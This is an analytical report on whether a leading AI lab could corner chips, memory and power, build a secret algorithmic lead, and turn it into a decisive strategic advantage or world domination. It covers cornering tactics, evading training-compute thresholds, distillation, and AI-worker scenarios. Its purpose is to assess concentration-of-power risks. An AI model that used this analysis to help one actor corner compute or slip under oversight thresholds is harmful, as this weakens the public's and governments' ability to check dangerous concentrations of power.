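An AI chip passes through several companies before a lab can use it. Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than half of the world's AI compute, and Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. A lab that wanted most of the supply at the design stage would have to make deals with several companies, some of which have labs of their own.

Almost all of these designs then go to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. A buyer that held most of TSMC's advanced capacity would control most of the world's new AI chips, whatever their design. Apple reportedly did this with phone and laptop chips in 2023, when it took nearly all of TSMC's first output from a new generation of manufacturing. Samsung is the main alternative. OpenAI has said that Samsung could make its next processors, though Tom's Hardware expects OpenAI to use TSMC as well (*OpenAI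 says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*). But Hsiao (2026) reports in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry* that Samsung's factories were running out of capacity by September 2026.

In the next stage, *packaging*, a manufacturer joins the processor to its memory. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's 2026 capacity for the main packaging method. Three large companies make the memory. Two of them, Samsung and SK hynix, together produce roughly 78% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. AI processors use a faster, stacked form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory.

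Electricity is the hardest input to corner. A lab with 5 gigawatts of data centres running all year would use 44 terawatt-hours, about 0.15% of the world's electricity. It could still delay a rival locally by taking a region's available grid connections or by ordering gas turbines years ahead, but the rival could build elsewhere.

In October 2026 Nvidia reserved capacity at nearly all of these stages. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of packaging, chip testing, optical parts and substrates, the boards on which chips sit. Nvidia is helping to pay for the suppliers' expansion, which will add supply in 2027 and 2028. The reservations in effect exclude other buyers from the capacity Nvidia has financed, but they don't commit the suppliers to serving only Nvidia.

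These deals mainly hurt companies that design competing chips. Nvidia sells to nearly every lab, so the deals give no lab an advantage unless Nvidia chooses to favour one. Nvidia, which wants many customers, therefore controls most of the stages of the supply chain that one buyer could dominate.

### OpenAI's claim on the world's memory

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix for memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. DIGITIMES reported that both suppliers confirmed that OpenAI had asked for as many as 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. A wafer is a disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* cites a forecast world capacity of 2.25 million wafers a month, of which 900,000 is 40%.

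If all 900,000 wafers came from existing production, OpenAI would take about half of what Samsung and SK hynix make. But OpenAI (2025) announced the number as a target for scaling up production. If every wafer were additional, world capacity would rise to 3.15 million a month, OpenAI's share would be 29%, and nobody else would lose any memory. The actual effect probably lies between these two cases. OpenAI planned to buy the wafers uncut. According to Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional*, this left open what kind of memory they would become.

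The letters obliged nobody to buy or deliver anything, but The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* reports that contract prices for DRAM surged after the announcement. In December 2025 Micron, the third large maker, closed its consumer brand, Crucial, to concentrate on business customers and data centres. Demand for AI was rising everywhere, so OpenAI's letters were probably only one cause. But other buyers can't easily tell a firm order from an expression of interest, so an announcement can make them pay more before the company that made it has spent anything.

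OpenAI gained little lasting protection from this. The 2025 agreements were never legally exclusive, and a year later they weren't exclusive in practice. In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans to expand their Texas campus from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts. By November, Altman was back in Seoul looking for memory and money (Jie, 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*). *Sam Altman meets with Samsung, SK as memory crunch deepens* (Wang, 2026) links the visit to tightening supplies and growing commitments to major AI customers. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*, the companies announced no new memory deal, and Samsung had already sold all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2027.

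### The Hunt brothers' silver

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, bought huge amounts of silver in 1979 with Saudi partners. They also bought futures, which are contracts for later delivery. Most traders sell such contracts before they expire, but the Hunts often took the metal, which removed it from the market. By common estimates, they came to control about a third of the world's silver not held by governments. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to almost $50 in January 1980.

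At that price, families sold their cutlery and coins for melting, which added a large new supply within weeks. COMEX, the New York exchange where much of the trading took place, limited how many contracts one trader could hold. On 21 January it barred traders from opening new positions, so the Hunts could no longer support the price by buying more.

The Hunt brothers had also borrowed heavily against their silver. As the price fell, their brokers demanded cash to cover the losses, and in late March the brothers could not pay. Silver dropped below $11 on 27 March. Banks then arranged a $1.1 billion loan because the Hunts' default threatened to bankrupt their brokers too. The brothers had little use for the metal, so they could profit only by selling it, and selling that much would have pushed the price down even without the exchange's new rules.

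### Apple's flash memory

In September 2005 Apple launched the iPod nano, a music player that stored songs on flash memory instead of a hard disk. That November it announced agreements with Hynix, Intel, Micron, Samsung and Toshiba to supply it with flash memory until 2010, and said it would prepay $1.25 billion. Some rival makers of music players complained that they couldn't get enough memory.

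The agreements lasted because both sides gained from them. The manufacturers got cash to expand, and Apple sold the memory inside its players at a profit. Apple had paid from its own reserves, so no lender could force it to sell. It later used the method again. In January 2011 Tim Cook, then its chief operating officer, compared $3.9 billion of new component commitments to the flash deal.

Apple's deal kept flash memory from its competitors only briefly. The manufacturers expanded, prices fell steeply over the next two years, and competitors could buy what they needed. SanDisk, one of the strongest, made flash memory in a joint venture with Toshiba, so Apple could never have cut it off. Google is in a similar position in AI because it designs its own chips and has its own lab.

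### Would a corner on AI chips hold?

New chips would reach the market more slowly than new silver did. A chip factory takes two years or more to build, and the expansion Nvidia is paying for in 2026 will take until 2027 and 2028. A corner might therefore last through the one-year head start that matters most in the growth models.

Even then, the leader could not get all the world's compute, because everyone else would keep the chips they already had. Suppose it starts with 15% of the total, which grows 2.6-fold a year. If it took half of all new chips for a year, its share would rise to 37%. To match everyone else combined, it would then need algorithms 1.7 times as efficient as theirs, instead of 5.7 times. If it took every new chip, its share would be 47% after six months and 67% after a year, but this would use nearly all of the roughly $1 trillion that the world invests in compute each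 year. If the price or the danger were high enough, other owners could also put chips now used to select advertisements to another use, much as families sold their silver when its price soared in 1980.

Being able to buy from several chip designers gives a follower only limited protection. If a leader bought up Nvidia's output, the follower could turn to chips from Google, Amazon or AMD. But those chips also need TSMC's factories and memory from the same few makers, so cornering either would affect them all. Samsung's factories are nearly full as well, so a follower might not find another manufacturer in time.

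A lab resembles Apple more than the Hunts, because it uses its chips for research and customers' requests and doesn't need to sell them to make a profit. Hoarding idle chips would be expensive, since chips lose value in a way that silver does not. Chip rents fell by about 30% a year before 2026, so an idle stock worth $100 billion could lose $30 billion in a year. Resale by others would also weaken a corner. AIStockWire notes that data centre tenants often resell capacity as cloud compute, so a follower could rent from any of them unless the leader had bought them out too.

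Anthropic's financing is safer than the Hunts' in one respect. Anthropic owes fixed payments, so a fall in chip prices wouldn't by itself trigger a demand for cash. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes add interest to the debt at 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. At 9%, a dollar of unpaid rent would grow to $1.31 after three years. So a cash shortage like the one that ruined the Hunts in days might only make Anthropic's chips more expensive.

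But Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. Kahn reports that in June 2026 its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's own future commitments in November were 83 times as large. Its suppliers may also fail to deliver what it has reserved if they can't borrow enough. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late.

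### Suppliers that can say no

Nvidia decides who gets its chips when they are scarce, which gives it some of the power that the silver exchange had to change the rules overnight, though no such exchange exists for AI chips. *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, published by The Information, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long watched closely how the chips are divided among cloud customers. In February 2024 he told investors that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that were not ready for them, a policy that works against hoarding.

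Nvidia also has a commercial reason not to let one customer corner its supply. A customer that bought most of its output could bargain for lower prices, and would hurt Nvidia badly if it switched to chips of its own design. A leading lab might overcome this reluctance by paying much more than anyone else, but Nvidia would be giving up its other customers to depend on one it could not replace.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft can refuse too, since they develop models that compete with Anthropic's. Google and Amazon also attach conditions to some of their financing for Anthropic. According to Zinner, Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of compute capacity, and Google has promised up to $20 billion if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions. These terms reward Anthropic for growing but also give its suppliers some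 influence over how fast it can grow.

Even a large contract gives the buyer limited protection. If a cloud company withheld promised chips, Anthropic could sue, and could eventually end the agreement and stop paying. American courts usually award money for a broken contract and order the supplier to deliver only in unusual cases. The money would be of little help if it came two years later and the race had ended after one.

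### Competition law

American courts judge an exclusive contract mainly by how much of a market it closes to rivals and for how long. The Supreme Court set out this approach in *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), and lawyers often treat contracts that close off less than about 30 to 40% of a market as fairly safe. A binding agreement for 40% of the world's memory would have been near that threshold if it had barred the suppliers from serving others. Without such a clause, a lab could argue that it was reserving chips it needed, as large manufacturers do with parts.

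A leader that simply outbid everyone would be safer still. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a small sawmill in Washington State accused a much larger competitor of driving it out of business by bidding up the price of alder logs. Weyerhaeuser bought about 65% of the region's alder logs, and a jury awarded the sawmill damages that came to $79 million after tripling. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the legal standard behind the verdict. It ruled that a plaintiff must prove two things:

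- The buyer bid so high that it sold its own products for less than they cost to make.
- The buyer was dangerously likely to recover those losses later, by using its power over suppliers to push the price of the input down.

A leading lab would probably pass the first test. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Its total compute and infrastructure costs were 55% of revenue. A lab that outbids its rivals because it earns more from each chip generally doesn't need to sell at a loss. A plaintiff might have a better case against a lab that rented chips and left them idle, since the lab would be paying for chips that produced nothing.

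Lawsuits are also slow. Ross-Simmons closed its mill in 2001, six years before the Supreme Court ruled. A judge can order a temporary halt much sooner, but usually only if the plaintiff seems likely to win, and the *Weyerhaeuser* standard makes that difficult to show. Competition law could punish a corner or break up its results, but it probably wouldn't stop one in time to save a follower.

### Governments

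Governments can act faster than courts. Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can require companies to fill certain orders before others and can forbid hoarding materials the government has designated as scarce. The Trump administration used these powers for medical supplies in 2020. A president could also apply them to chips, either to limit one lab's lead or to have that lab's orders filled first.

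So far the United States has mostly rationed chips between countries. In 2025 the Senate passed a proposal that would have made chip makers offer their products to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries, but Congress left it out of the final law. Controls on exporting chips do not stop a foreign company from renting American chips in another country's data centre and using them over the internet. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 concerns this kind of rental.

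Restrictions on remote access can increase an American leader's advantage over labs in China by reducing the compute those labs can use, but they don't take chips from the leader's nearest American rivals. Those rivals may even find it easier to catch up if the chips that foreign companies give up return to the rental market. The size of the effect is uncertain because Epoch AI's counts leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

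The American government doesn't control the whole supply chain either. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, and Samsung and SK hynix make much of their memory in South Korea. South Korea's president attended the meeting before OpenAI announced its agreements in 2025. A leading lab that tried to take most of the world's chips would need the governments of Taiwan and South Korea to allow the shipments.

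## Measurements of algorithmic efficiency and the value of keeping it secret

A lab that can't get more chips can still do more with the ones it has. If its methods were nine times as efficient as everyone else's, it could do as much with 10% of the world's compute as everyone else could with the other 90%. A lab could build up such a lead sooner if algorithms improve quickly, and would keep it longer if other labs are slow to learn its methods.

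### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers usually fix a level of capability and track how fast the training compute needed to reach it falls. They can also fix the compute and compare capability. Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho does this with GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match it, which implies that efficiency grew 2 to 5 times a year.

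Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used many more models. They measured capability, C, from 38 benchmarks with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

C = k·ln(F) + b

where F is the compute used for training, k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same C with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation comes in several sizes built with the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

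The estimate of k comes from only twelve Llama models, and the result depends heavily on which models go into it. The Llama 2 models alone give an efficiency gain of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 20 times. If extra compute helped models less, more of their progress must have come from better algorithms.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

For some time the usual estimate was that algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year. It came from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered only pretraining and only models up to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, also based on research from 2024. Developers have since made large gains in post-training, and Ho's best guess for the whole training process is now tenfold a year, though he suggests this number is very rough.

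MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

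| Estimate | What it covers | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2–50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with an existing level | 16–60 times | 2–200, around a best guess of 20 |

The ranges overlap so much that the four figures could reflect the same trend. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of only 3.5 times a year for the whole training process, and note that nobody outside the labs has reliable compute figures for models since 2024.

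Some critics think a few wasteful models inflate the catch-up figure. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 probably reached high scores by using a very large amount of compute, which made the next models to match them look unusually efficient. Leaving both out lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 but doesn't change the median of 16. The estimate has other weaknesses. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models use less training compute partly because they use more compute when answering. The results also vary widely by level of capability, with a gain of 30,000 times a year at one level and only twofold at another.

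Catching up is also easier than going first. A follower can train on a better model's answers and reach that model's level with much less compute. As Ho points out, this does not let a developer go beyond the best existing model with the same compute. A leader therefore can't count on gains of 16 to 60 times a year, and rates of 3 to 10 times are a better guide to how fast it could build an edge. Fast catch-up also shortens the lead, because at 16 times a year a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute can match what the leader had ten months earlier.

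Wasteful models are still relevant to leads, because they show that labs can differ in efficiency at the same moment. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. The likelier explanation is that OpenAI had better methods than xAI, perhaps by a factor of five. If the gap instead reflected a month of progress across the field, efficiency would be improving by a factor of more than 200 million a year. The 2024 study assumed that all labs were equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias its result badly in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

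### How far ahead a lab would have to be

Suppose a lab has a share s of the world's compute and its algorithms are e times as efficient as everyone else's. Its effective compute is then s × e, while everyone else's is 1 − s. The two are equal when

e = (1 − s)/s

If the lab is t years ahead on a trend in which efficiency grows g-fold a year, its edge is g^t. To match everyone else combined, it needs a lead of

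t = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln(g)

A lab with 10% of the world's compute needs algorithms nine times as efficient as everyone else's to match the other 90%. That is a lead of 2.0 years if efficiency triples every year, 1.2 years if it grows sixfold a year, and slightly less than a year if it grows tenfold. The table gives the lead in months for other shares.

| Share of compute | Edge needed | Lead at 3 times a year | Lead at 6 times a year | Lead at 10 times a year |
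|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times | 32 months | 20 months | 15 months |
| 10% | 9 times | 24 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 15% | 5.7 times | 19 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 20% | 4 times | 15 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |

A lab has a one-year lead if everyone else has only now reached the methods it had a year ago. Keeping secrets for a year isn't enough to create that lead, because other labs make discoveries of their own in the meantime. If the lab's algorithms improve tenfold a year and everyone else's improve threefold, its advantage grows 3.3-fold a year and takes 1.8 years to reach ninefold.

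If some of a lab's gains leak, it needs a longer lead. Suppose half of each gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, becomes public immediately. Out of a sixfold gain, everyone then shares a factor of 2.45 and the lab keeps another factor of 2.45 to itself. Every lead in the table doubles, so the lab with 10% of the world's computing power needs 4.0, 2.5 or 1.9 years instead of 2.0, 1.2 or just under one. If its efficiency grows tenfold a year, a one-year lead would give it only 35% of everyone else's effective compute.

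The formula also treats everyone else as equally far behind, which is unrealistic while two or three labs are close together at the front. If the leader and a second lab each have 10% of the compute and equally good algorithms, the leader cannot outweigh everyone else combined, because the second lab alone matches it. If the second lab's algorithms are half as good as the leader's, the leader needs algorithms 16 times as good as those run on the remaining 80% of the compute.

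### Training, experiments and running models

So far this report has multiplied all of a lab's compute by e, but better methods may help some uses of chips more than others. The estimates in the first table are about training, but the amount of compute a lab needs to run its AI researchers matters just as much for a lead in automated research.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers caused part of that fall. Among open models, better algorithms cut the price by a factor of about 3 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli's main estimate of how quickly automated researchers become cheaper to run is a factor of 3.2 a year, based on the paper's data for one science benchmark.

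The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this threefold figure alongside two others, the 2024 pretraining estimate and Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. The three figures don't necessarily confirm one another, because one is about training models and another is about running them, and efficiency in training and running may not improve together.

Near-frontier experiments may gain nothing, as in Whitfill and Wu's model. The table applies all this to a lab with 10% of the world's compute and a one-year lead, assuming everyone divides their chips among the three uses the same way.

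| Use of chips | Edge after one year | Lab's effective compute, relative to everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Training final models | 10 times | 1.1 |
| Running AI researchers | 3.2 times | 0.36 |
| Near-frontier experiments | None | 0.11 |

Such a lab could train a model as good as any the rest of the world could build by pooling its chips. It would still have far fewer automated researchers, and it could run only a ninth as many large experiments to find further improvements. How much that matters depends on whether its better model also learns more from each experiment. The lab's training advantage may also shrink at smaller scales, if the efficiency gains depend on how much compute a developer uses.

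### How methods leak

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, and said little about how it worked. Several other labs had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. About seven months after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team came close to reproducing it, again with limited public information. Even without full details, other researchers learned from each release that the problem could be solved and was worth their time.

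Staff who change jobs or talk to friends at other labs carry methods both to and from the labs with the most compute. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for living costs, so talent also moves to the labs with the most compute. Those labs also read published papers and can copy whatever a smaller competitor reveals. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying closes much of a tenfold gap in compute. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese labs with far less compute than the leaders, still use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. They would probably not do this if they could copy everything they needed.

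Training on a rival's outputs probably helps followers most. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from DeepSeek-R1 can be enough to transfer much of its ability to a smaller model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

It is uncertain how much compute copying in this way saves. On some mathematics tests it cuts the compute needed by several orders of magnitude, but Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of tasks is only several-fold. Small copies also perform much worse than the original. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, while versions of Qwen trained on its answers solved 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion.

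If copying saves followers a factor of three, a leader with 10% of the world's compute needs a 27-fold efficiency edge to keep a ninefold edge after copying. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that is a lead of 1.8 years instead of 1.2. The leader can prevent this kind of copying by not releasing its best model, but it then gives up the revenue from that model.

Most of the gains may come from better data instead of better algorithms. Ho suspects this because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, yet tenfold progress a year over the almost six years between them would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency. Good data are harder to pass on in conversation than a clever idea. But a company that makes training data can sell similar data to several labs, and anyone who trains on a model's answers gets some of what the model learned from its data.

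### A secret with an expiry date

Leaks usually take time, and a constant delay limits the leader's edge in algorithmic efficiency. If everyone else learns each method seven months after the leader discovers it, the edge can't exceed 1.9 times if the leader's efficiency triples each year, 2.8 times if it grows sixfold, or 3.8 times if it grows tenfold. Even with tenfold growth, the leader would need at least 21% of the world's compute to match everyone else combined.

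The AlphaFold team's seven months are counted from the release, though, and labs use their methods before they release anything. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three internal models on a chart that Anthropic published on 4 December. The models date from August, September and November, and Anthropic had released none of them. If the August model relied on new methods, rivals had by then gone almost four months without a release to study.

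Lengthening the delay from seven months to eleven greatly reduces the share of the world's compute a lab would need to match everyone else combined. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, an eleven-month delay allows an 8.3-fold efficiency edge, and the lab would need only about 11%, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It would need 16% if efficiency improves sixfold a year and 27% if it improves threefold. These figures still assume that all rivals are equally far behind, which would be false if a second lab had made the same discoveries and was also keeping them secret.

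Automated research would change both the speed of progress and the delay before competitors copy a new method. Automated researchers don't leave to join a competitor, and a lab that relied on them could limit its best methods to a few staff. But a follower with its own automated researchers could reconstruct a method much faster than people can. If discovery and copying both became twice as fast, the leader's edge would stay the same, because it would make twice as much progress per month but keep each advance to itself for half as long.

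### What labs try to hide

Kaplan writes that labs rarely share data like the loss curve he published for Anthropic. Labs used to guard such curves closely because they can reveal how good a lab's data, model design and algorithms are. Labs also keep the size of their training runs secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the company's figure would weaken its competitive position somewhat, but that the issue had become too important to stay silent.

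When METR assessed Anthropic, the two had agreed that METR could say whether the company had removed anything important, even if it could not say what. Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, so it evidently believed it knew things they did not.

That doesn't establish how large its edge is. McCandlish said Anthropic thinks it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, but he acknowledged that it can't see their data. Every lab may overrate its own secrets, since it knows all of its own methods and only some of its rivals'. The quick spread of reasoning models suggests that at least some well-kept secrets gave a lead of only a few months.

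### What chip counts miss

Suppose a government can see that one lab has 100,000 chips and another has 300,000. If the first lab's algorithms are six times as efficient as the second's, the first lab has twice as much effective compute, but the government cannot tell this from the chip counts.

Training-compute thresholds have the same problem. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, fell outside the rules because they relied on this threshold alone. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, although it expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

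Lowering the threshold tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, offsets 2.1 years of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, 1.3 years if it grows sixfold and one year if it grows tenfold. The lower threshold is less effective against a lab that keeps more efficient methods secret. If its methods were nine times as efficient as everyone else's, the lab could stay just below the new threshold and still train a model that would take other developers about 9 × 10^25 operations, almost the old threshold.

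Plan A, a proposed international agreement described by backslashN, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances while governments monitored every computing cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. Publication would remove a leader's secret advantage, but it would also help anyone working on a smaller, unmonitored cluster. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, and that a pause in development could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities themselves require, which may still be more than a small cluster can provide.

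Monitoring chips remains more useful against a lab that discovers its own methods than against one that copies or steals them, because discovery takes many experiments, which use chips even if the final training run is small. A regulator that tracked the lab's total compute would see this activity without knowing what the lab had learned, but would miss most of it if it looked only at single training runs.

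Limits based on results avoid some of these difficulties. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that labs agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This limit would apply however little compute a lab used to reach that loss. But Kaplan points out that a lab could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning. McCandlish suggested that rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

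Outsiders would need to know both the training compute and the capability of each of a lab's models over several years to measure its efficiency directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask labs to publish training compute for models since 2024. These figures would also help settle whether automated research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency grew fastest in one fifth of the cases, and 85% of those led to an explosion, compared with none of the fifth where it grew slowest. Anthropic has now published its loss curve and an upper limit on the compute behind most of its 2026 models, but outsiders cannot calculate how efficient its methods are without exact figures for each model.

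## Scenario analyses: does a decisive advantage need a dominant share of compute?

Whether a leading lab needs most of the world's chips depends on what would make its lead decisive. Matching the rest of the world's effective compute does not automatically give a lab power over everyone else, and a lab with less might still have enough for its aims.

### What a decisive advantage requires

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines an actor as having one if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination," as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The actor can have the advantage without using it.

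How large an advantage a lab needs depends on its opposition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Domination is also harder than destruction. Several countries could destroy an enemy with nuclear weapons, but none rules the world, because others could strike back. A lab might therefore be able to cause a catastrophe long before it could dominate anyone.

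A leader seeking domination might need better AI systems than anyone else, more of them than everyone else combined, or control of physical things such as factories, power stations and weapons. A lab needs enough chips to discover and train the best system, and 10 or 15% of the world's total may well be enough. Running more systems than everyone else combined takes either most of the world's chips or much more efficient software. Physical control depends on land, machines and other people's cooperation. Chips can help a lab obtain these but can't replace them.

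### Counting AI workers

The simplest argument that a leader needs a dominant share starts from this equation:

number of AI workers = inference compute ÷ compute used by each worker

AI 2027 projects a world total of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, with the leading company using 6% of its compute to run AI researchers. If the leader has 15% of the world's compute, everyone uses 6% of their compute to run AI researchers, and each AI researcher needs one H100-equivalent, then the leader has 900,000 AI researchers and everyone else has 5.1 million, or 5.7 times as many. If the leader's software lets each AI researcher run on a quarter of the compute, the leader has 3.6 million, which is still fewer than everyone else has.

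The leader could overtake the others by using more of its chips to run AI workers. If it used 25% of its chips this way instead of 6%, it would have 15 million workers. AI 2027 predicts that a leader wouldn't do this for research, because the extra researchers would have too little compute for experiments. But work such as planning or searching software for flaws needs few experiments, so a leader could move many more chips to it in an emergency. The others could do the same if they knew about the emergency.

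A lab can also use some of its efficiency gains to make its AI workers faster and smarter instead of adding more of them. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold gain in effective compute might provide a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Copies and speed together account for a factor of 4,000, and the rest of the gain makes each copy smarter.

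The table assumes that smaller gains divide in the same proportions on a logarithmic scale. It shows how much thinking a leader's AI workers could do relative to everyone else's, without counting their higher quality.

| Leader's efficiency edge | Gain in thinking per chip | Leader's total with 15% of compute | Leader's total with 7.5% of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.3 times | 0.4 | 0.2 |
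| 18 times | 5.7 times | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 66 times | 12 times | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 300 times | 31 times | 5.4 | 2.5 |

A leader with 15% of the world's compute needs an edge of 5.7 to match everyone else's effective compute, and an edge of 18 to match the amount of thinking they can do. Between those values, it has fewer but better workers than the rest of the world. Davidson and Houlden's simulations imply an edge of roughly 300 over a follower a year behind, which would give the leader both more workers and better ones. But Greenblatt's figures are a guess, and nobody knows whether smaller gains would divide between the number and quality of workers in the same way.

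A model of combat published in 1916 by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester can be used to compare a few good workers with many worse ones. When every unit can fire at every enemy, a side's strength equals the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number, so a side outnumbered 5.7 to one needs units 32 times as good to match its enemy. If the units fight one at a time, units 5.7 times as good are enough. AI workers defending separate computer networks are closer to the second case, because an attacker can choose one network and ignore the rest. Defenders who share what they learn after each attack would make better use of their numbers.

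### Allies, defenders and governments

The leader's rivals could also pool their chips. In AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2027, the leader uses 20% of the world's compute, Google's frontier lab 16% and xAI 12%. Together, the two rivals would have 1.4 times the leader's compute.

Pooling could help the rivals even more if they shared their methods. Suppose a leader with 15% of the world's compute has algorithms four times as efficient as most of its rivals', but only twice as efficient as the second-best lab's. If the second-best lab shared its methods with the other rivals, the leader's effective compute would fall from about 0.7 to 0.35 times everyone else's combined. Competing companies would be reluctant to do this, and moving work between different kinds of chips takes time. A government could force them to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) suggests that governments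 might merge AI projects to combine their compute or improve security. But they might build on the leader's project, and pooling would then extend its lead.

Rivals may also be able to defend themselves with weaker models. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It also found that agents solve harder tasks when given more compute per task. A defender with plenty of chips could therefore partly make up for a weaker model by letting it work longer. The defender can also study its own systems from the inside, which an attacker usually can't.

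However, one of the best examples of AI-assisted defence depended on a leading lab's help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month with access to Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, they would have had to find those bugs with weaker tools.

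Finally, every lab's data centres stand on some government's territory. A government can cut off their electricity, take them over or stop the sale of new chips. Forethought thinks a government would have very strong reasons to intervene if a company were gaining industrial power that it could turn into military power. But the government might not notice in time, because labs already use models internally for months before releasing them.

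### When more workers don't help

A large number of mediocre AI workers can't necessarily do what one excellent worker can. Tadepalli made this point about research, and a recent security test provides some evidence that it also applies to hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

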